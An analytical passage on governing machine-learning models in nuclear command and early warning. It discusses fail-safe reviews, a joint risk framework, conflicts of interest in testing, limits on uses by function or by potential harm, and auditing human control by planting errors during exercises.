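Williams proposes fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts would periodically look for ways that nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately, but Williams doubts that either assumption is still safe. A review can find problems that no test of a model would reveal. In 1979, for example, a good review might have supported NORAD's request for a separate test computer. However, if reviews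 take place only every few years, their findings will mostly concern models that engineers have since replaced, so it would be better to require a review whenever a model gains a new source of data or a new use.

The Federation's policy memo proposes that Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the agency that looks after the warheads and two Pentagon policy offices jointly write a common risk framework. The framework would measure how often a model invents facts when it works with realistic military data. It would also test the model with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and subject both the model and the operators to simulated attacks. Testing people and software together is the most useful part, since it would help fill the gap left by the experiments on cadets and language models.

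The memo is less convincing when it gives the job of applying the framework to Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office. Strategic Command knows the operations best, but it also wants the technology and has told Congress that AI is integral to its mission. The Air Force would not let a weapon's developers verify their own code, and the same caution should apply to a command eager to adopt a model. The framework also needs pass marks, because without them an office could measure a model's errors carefully and install it regardless of the results.

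Limits by function avoid some of these difficulties by ruling out certain uses regardless of test results. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* judges automated retaliatory launch and fully autonomous nuclear weapons to be highly risky. Few people would disagree, but intermediate uses are harder to classify. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists planning as an area where AI could make nuclear operations more efficient, while the workshop's participants considered it one of the riskier uses. They also rated early warning, where older kinds of AI already combine data, as low-stakes, but the Federation's own memo rates it as high-stakes.

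Instead of classifying uses of machine learning by function, such as early warning, it may make more sense to classify them by how much harm a wrong output could do before somebody noticed. A program that finds faulty sensors and one that declares an attack both belong to early warning, but the second needs much more proof. It would also make sense to ban uses for which no feasible trial could show an acceptable error rate.

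Finally, governments could make their promises of human control easier to check. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Washington may be moving in the opposite direction. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026), a House defence bill would require the government's report on nuclear forces and command systems every four years instead of every two.

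Auditors could measure human control more easily than a warning model's false alarms. They could plant errors in the software's assessments during exercises and count how many the officers caught. If the officers caught all of 60, the auditors could conclude that they miss fewer than about 5 per cent of errors of that kind. But the officers would know they were in an exercise and might be unusually alert. Planting the errors during ordinary shifts would give a more realistic result but could set off a false alarm, as test data on a live display did at NORAD in November 1979.
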